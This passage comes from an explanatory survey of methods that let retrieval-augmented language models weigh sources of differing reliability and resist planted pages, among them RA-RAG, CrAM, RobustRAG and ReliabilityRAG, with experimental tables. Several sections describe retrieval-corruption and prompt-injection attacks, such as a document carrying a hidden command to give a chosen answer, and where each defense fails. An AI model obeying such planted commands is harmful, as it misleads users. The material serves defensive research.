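For a new question, the program starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until it has four sources with relevant information. It then takes a weighted vote among those four.

The test used short factual questions and nine simulated sources. Good sources gave true information 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one set of questions, Natural Questions. Without documents, the model scored 25.3%.

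| Method | 1 bad source of 9 | 5 bad | 7 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents together | 61.2% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| Equal vote | 74.0% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
| Weighted vote, true reliabilities known | 74.5% | 67.0% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did about as well as a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were bad. It relies on agreement between sources, and the bad ones rarely agreed with each other. Each picked its false answer at random from nine possibilities, so two bad sources gave the same answer to only about 10% of the questions they both answered, compared with 81% for two good ones.

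A yes/no claim has only one wrong answer, so sources that are wrong must agree. Two bad sources would then match each other 82% of the time, as often as two good ones. With seven bad sources out of nine, the method would treat the bad sources' answers as true and rate the two good sources as unreliable. The results with seven bad sources therefore don't apply to claim verification, where the method needs most sources to be good.

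Without the check in step 1, a model may answer from memory, and unreliable sources would then get credit for what it already knew. On another set of questions, when the documents were irrelevant, Llama 3 still answered correctly 26% of the time without the check and 4% with it. In a test with four bad sources that seldom covered the question, leaving out the check lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%.

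With 1,000 simulated sources, choosing four also cut GPT-4o mini's requests per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Taking the four most reliable sources without checking their relevance reduced accuracy to 68.9%.

Hwang and colleagues also ran a test much closer to claim verification. They collected statements by two politicians and posts by a breaking-news account on X, turned each into a yes/no question, and had GPT-4o mini answer the questions from Google News results.

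| Speaker | Claims | Actually true | Estimated true | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% |
| News account on X | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% |

The estimates are close, but the verdicts on the politicians may have been easy to reach. PolitiFact had already checked all their statements, and the news search may have found articles that repeated its conclusions. For the X account, always answering "true" would have been right 73.8% of the time, and the method beat that by less than six points. The researchers attribute the weaker result for this account to a shortage of other sources on very recent events. A claim checker would have the same difficulty with a new rumour.

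RA-RAG's estimates can also go out of date, for instance if someone hacks a reliable account. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) proposes updating each source's reliability after every query, according to how its documents scored.

### How a weighted vote works

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before anyone checks it. A source that is right with probability p then multiplies the odds of whatever it reports by p/(1 − p). Several independent sources multiply the odds several times, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The right weight for each source is therefore

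weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The stronger source therefore outweighs five of the weaker ones, which have a combined weight of 2.03, but not six, which have 2.43. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero because it is no better than a coin toss.

A source that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its support counts against a claim. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), a study of votes among language models, notes this and a more basic limit: a weighted vote can only return an answer that at least one voter gave. If every page in the packet repeats a false rumour, no set of weights will produce "refuted".

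When a question has more than two possible answers, agreement is stronger evidence, because independent sources are less likely to make the same mistake. RA-RAG reflects this by giving each source a weight of N × reliability − 1, where N is the number of sources. With nine sources, a source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 4.4, so two weak sources outvote a strong one. That is reasonable for an open question with many possible wrong answers. For a yes/no claim, it should take six weak sources to outvote the strong one, so a much smaller N would be better.

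### When the sources copied one another

If the six weak sources all copied one page, they should together get a single weight of 0.41, but the program still adds up six weights and chooses their answer.

| Sources that contradict the strong one | Weight in the vote | Winner | Chance that the strong source is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent | 2.03 | Strong source | 54% |
| Six independent | 2.43 | Six weak sources | 44% |
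| Six copies of one page | 2.43 | Six weak sources | 86% |

In the last row, the vote picks an answer that has only a 14% chance of being right. Estimating reliability from agreement makes this worse. Copies always agree, so they score well in the first round, get more weight and score even better in the next. RA-RAG's experiments did not test this, because Hwang and colleagues generated each simulated source independently, unlike copied or planted pages on the web.

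Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, measured how shared errors affect estimates of reliability, using 13 AI agents in place of websites. Six agents used the same model, Llama 3.2, and answered 43% to 49% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Four used Qwen 2.5 and answered 76% to 83% correctly. A majority vote scored 62.4%. A standard method that estimates each agent's reliability from its agreement with the others scored 50.0%, because it ranked the Llama agents as the most reliable and gave the same answer as most of them 98.8% of the time. The same method beat majority voting on simulated agents that made errors independently, so the shared errors caused the failure.

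The proposed remedy gives each agent in a group of k related agents 1/k of a vote. This raised accuracy to 71.6%. On a larger set of 10,000 questions, it scored 70.7%, compared with 67.4% for majority voting. But the remedy helps only when the related agents are weak. Berti-Equille also tried hundreds of smaller combinations of the same agents. On MMLU, the remedy helped in 98% of random combinations where the largest group was not the most accurate, and hurt in 84% of those where it was. Neither of the two statistics she tried could distinguish these cases unless some of the correct answers were known.

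Using a few labelled questions to pick the single best agent worked better than any of the voting methods. With 20 labelled questions, this approach scored 80.5% on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for the discounted vote. It is harder to apply on the web, where a checker needs ratings for thousands of sites and most of them will have nothing on any given set of 20 questions. Still, the result suggests that a small set of human-checked claims would help more than a more elaborate vote.

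To discount copies, a program also has to find them. An established method looks for shared mistakes, since two sites with the same unusual error have probably copied. This method fails when the copies are in the majority, because the program then treats their mistake as correct. When Berti-Equille added a large group of artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer, this method scored about 46%. Grouping agents by how often they agreed, right or wrong, scored about 72%, and grouping them by known origin scored about 86%. For web pages, the best clues to origin are probably credit lines and publication times, such as those that link the reports about Pogba to 195sports.

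### Training a model to use credibility labels

Developers can also train the model itself. Earlier experiments trained models to be less sensitive to repeated text and to abstain more readily when evidence was missing. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed credibility-aware generation, in which each passage in the prompt has a label of high, medium or low credibility and the model learns to take the labels into account.

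To make training examples, the researchers took existing sets of questions and answers and had a search model label the passages. They then gave GPT-3.5 each question with its correct answer and the labelled passages, and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels. Finally, they trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations.

The training labels came from the search model's scores, so they measured relevance. The trained model therefore learned to follow the labels it is given, not to recognise trustworthy publishers. In the tests, the labels also reflected dates and, where it mattered, the source's reliability.

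The next table shows the share of correct answers on two tests for three versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, all given labelled passages. In one test, a news quiz, three quarters of the articles were fakes written by language models. In the other, most passages were outdated or irrelevant.

| Version | News quiz with fake articles | Time-sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 21.3% | 48.6% |
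| Trained on the same questions without labels | 38.3% | 58.9% |
| Credibility-aware training | 44.2% | 82.6% |

The middle row shows that most of the gain on the news quiz came from ordinary training on questions with passages. Credibility-aware training added only about six points on the quiz, but its advantage was much larger on time-sensitive questions. A Mistral model gained more on the quiz, from 31.5% to 61.3%, but the researchers did not report a version trained without labels.

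The quiz labels were also unrealistically accurate, since the researchers knew which articles they had faked. Pan and colleagues compared the search model's labels with perfect ones on three sets of questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several passages, the trained Llama 7B scored 34.0% with the search model's labels and 62.6% with perfect labels. On another set, the difference was under one point. The perfect labels marked exactly the passages that contained the answer. Even an ideal credibility rating would not do that, so the larger gap probably overstates the value of better ratings.

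They did not test labels that were wrong in a harmful way, such as "high" on a planted page and "low" on the page that refutes it. A model trained to follow labels would presumably do worse there than a model that had never seen labels.

### Reducing attention to doubtful passages

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, found a way to use credibility scores without retraining the model. As a language model writes each word, components called attention heads determine how much each earlier word influences it. CrAM reduces the influence of words from doubtful documents. It first rescales the documents' credibility scores to run from 0 to 1:

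new score = (score − lowest score)/(highest score − lowest score)

It then multiplies the attention to each word by its document's new score and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally among three documents with scores of 9, 7 and 5. The new scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the head's attention becomes 67%, 33% and 0%.

CrAM makes this change only in the heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, the researchers gave the model a false document, changed one head at a time and measured how far the probability of the false answer fell. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, accuracy was 36.9% when they changed only the chosen heads and 22.4% when they changed every head.

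The rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring document zero attention in the chosen heads, even if its score is only slightly lower than the others. Scores of 9.0, 8.9 and 8.8 produce the same three weights as 9, 7 and 5, so CrAM would largely ignore one page in a packet of uniformly good ones.

The main test mixed four genuine Wikipedia passages with one false passage written by GPT-3.5. The passages' scores were either perfect or came from GPT-3.5, which rated each passage from its own knowledge. GPT-3.5 scored a randomly chosen genuine passage above a randomly chosen false one about 80% of the time. The following accuracy figures are for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions.

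| Use of the scores | Perfect scores | GPT-3.5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Scores written in the prompt | 29.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-scoring passages removed | not tested | 26.6% |
| CrAM | 36.9% | 30.7% |

With imperfect scores, CrAM did about six points worse, but still better than the alternatives. It also did better than removing the passages, which is further evidence that a checker should keep doubtful pages and give them less influence. With perfect scores, it even did better than the model given only the four genuine passages (33.1%). The researchers attribute this to the false passages, which often mentioned the right answer while denying it. When they blanked out those answers, CrAM's result fell to 33.8%.

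GPT-3.5 could rate these passages because they concerned facts it mostly knew. Its ratings would probably be much worse for news published after its training, where a checker most needs them. CrAM also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so developers can't add it to a model they can use only through a company's server.

### Answering from each document separately

The other methods use no credibility scores and instead limit the harm any one page can do by having the model read the pages separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as RobustRAG. The model answers from each passage or small group of passages alone. The program counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards those that appear in only a few. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing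 the passages again. A second version combines the probabilities that the separate runs assign to each next word.

The advantage of this design is that researchers can prove when planted pages cannot change the verdict. Suppose the system takes a plain vote among fixed verdicts, a search returns ten passages, and an attacker plants one, which pushes out the last genuine result. If six of the nine remaining passages lead to "refuted" and three to "supported", the planted page can at most narrow the vote to 6 to 4. The verdict is safe whatever the page contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. In general, the leading verdict must be ahead among the genuine passages by more than the number of planted pages. With three planted pages, seven genuine ones remain, and a 5 to 2 lead could become a 5 to 5 tie.

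On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and its proof guaranteed correct answers under attack for 38%. The other questions were not necessarily vulnerable. Most of the tests allowed one malicious passage among ten. In actual attacks, the method reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

The guarantee doesn't cover attacks with more planted pages than the chosen number, and it doesn't make honest but mistaken pages more accurate. Researchers calculate it from test data where they know which passages are genuine, so they can't calculate it for live search results. When seven of nine sources were bad in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, RobustRAG scored 20.1%, worse than the model scored with no documents.

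### Keeping the largest group that agrees

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) designed *ReliabilityRAG* to lose less information than RobustRAG, which keeps only keywords. Like RobustRAG, the method starts with a separate answer from each document. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, which takes 45 comparisons for ten documents. The method finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the main model reads those documents in full. If two sets are equally large, the method chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

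The table compares the methods using GPT-4o mini and ten documents. In the attacks, one document contained a hidden command to give a particular answer. RealtimeQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and GPT-4o graded the biographies from 0 to 100.

| Method | News, clean | News, first document attacked | News, last attacked | Biographies, clean | Biographies, first attacked | Biographies, last attacked |
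|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents together | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The RobustRAG defense lowered scores by six points on clean news questions and about 20 on biographies, while ReliabilityRAG lowered them by about one point on each. The loss depends on the model. With Llama 3.2 3B, RobustRAG did no worse than the undefended system on clean news questions, and Xiang and colleagues had also found no loss there.

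ReliabilityRAG also has a guarantee, but a weaker one. If at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the contradiction detector makes few enough errors, the probability that the guarantee holds approaches certainty as the number of documents grows. With ten documents, two of them malicious, the formula requires the detector to raise false alarms on fewer than about 6% of pairs of genuine answers. If false alarms are close to that limit, the detector must also miss no more than about 14% of the contradictions between genuine and malicious answers. The detector that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests involve a different task, but the figures suggest that the conditions could easily fail in practice.

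For larger searches, the program draws 20 random pairs from 50 documents, favouring those near the top, and compares the answers from each pair. Each pair has about a 19% chance of including the first document and about a 0.1% chance of including the last. With GPT-4o mini, attacking the last document therefore had no effect on news accuracy (77%), while attacking the first lowered it to 69%. But the program would also almost never read a genuine denial near the bottom of the results.

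### What this means for verdicts

Shen and colleagues tested ReliabilityRAG on question answering and biographies. If the only answers are "supported" and "refuted", every supporting page contradicts every refuting one, so the largest consistent set is whichever side has more pages. ReliabilityRAG then becomes a majority vote that uses search rank to break ties, and the model never receives the losing side's evidence. In the first hours of the Pogba rumour, this vote could have excluded his denial.

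In Ge and colleagues' experiment with conflicting search results, a majority vote over separate passages was hardly better than always answering "no". Discarding passages that don't answer the question, as RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG do, might have helped. But this could also remove a page that settles a claim only in combination with another, as with the two sentences needed to refute the claim about *Telos*. RobustRAG can allow for this by putting several passages in each group, but that leaves fewer votes, so one planted page affects a larger share of them.

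*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) proposes a debate instead, called MADAM-RAG. A separate copy of the model reads each page and answers from it. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with a joint answer and an explanation. The first copies then read the summary and can revise their answers, over several rounds. A debate could combine facts from two pages, which a vote can't do. However, a false page can influence the summary, and through it every answer in the next round, so the guarantee proved for isolated answers no longer applies.
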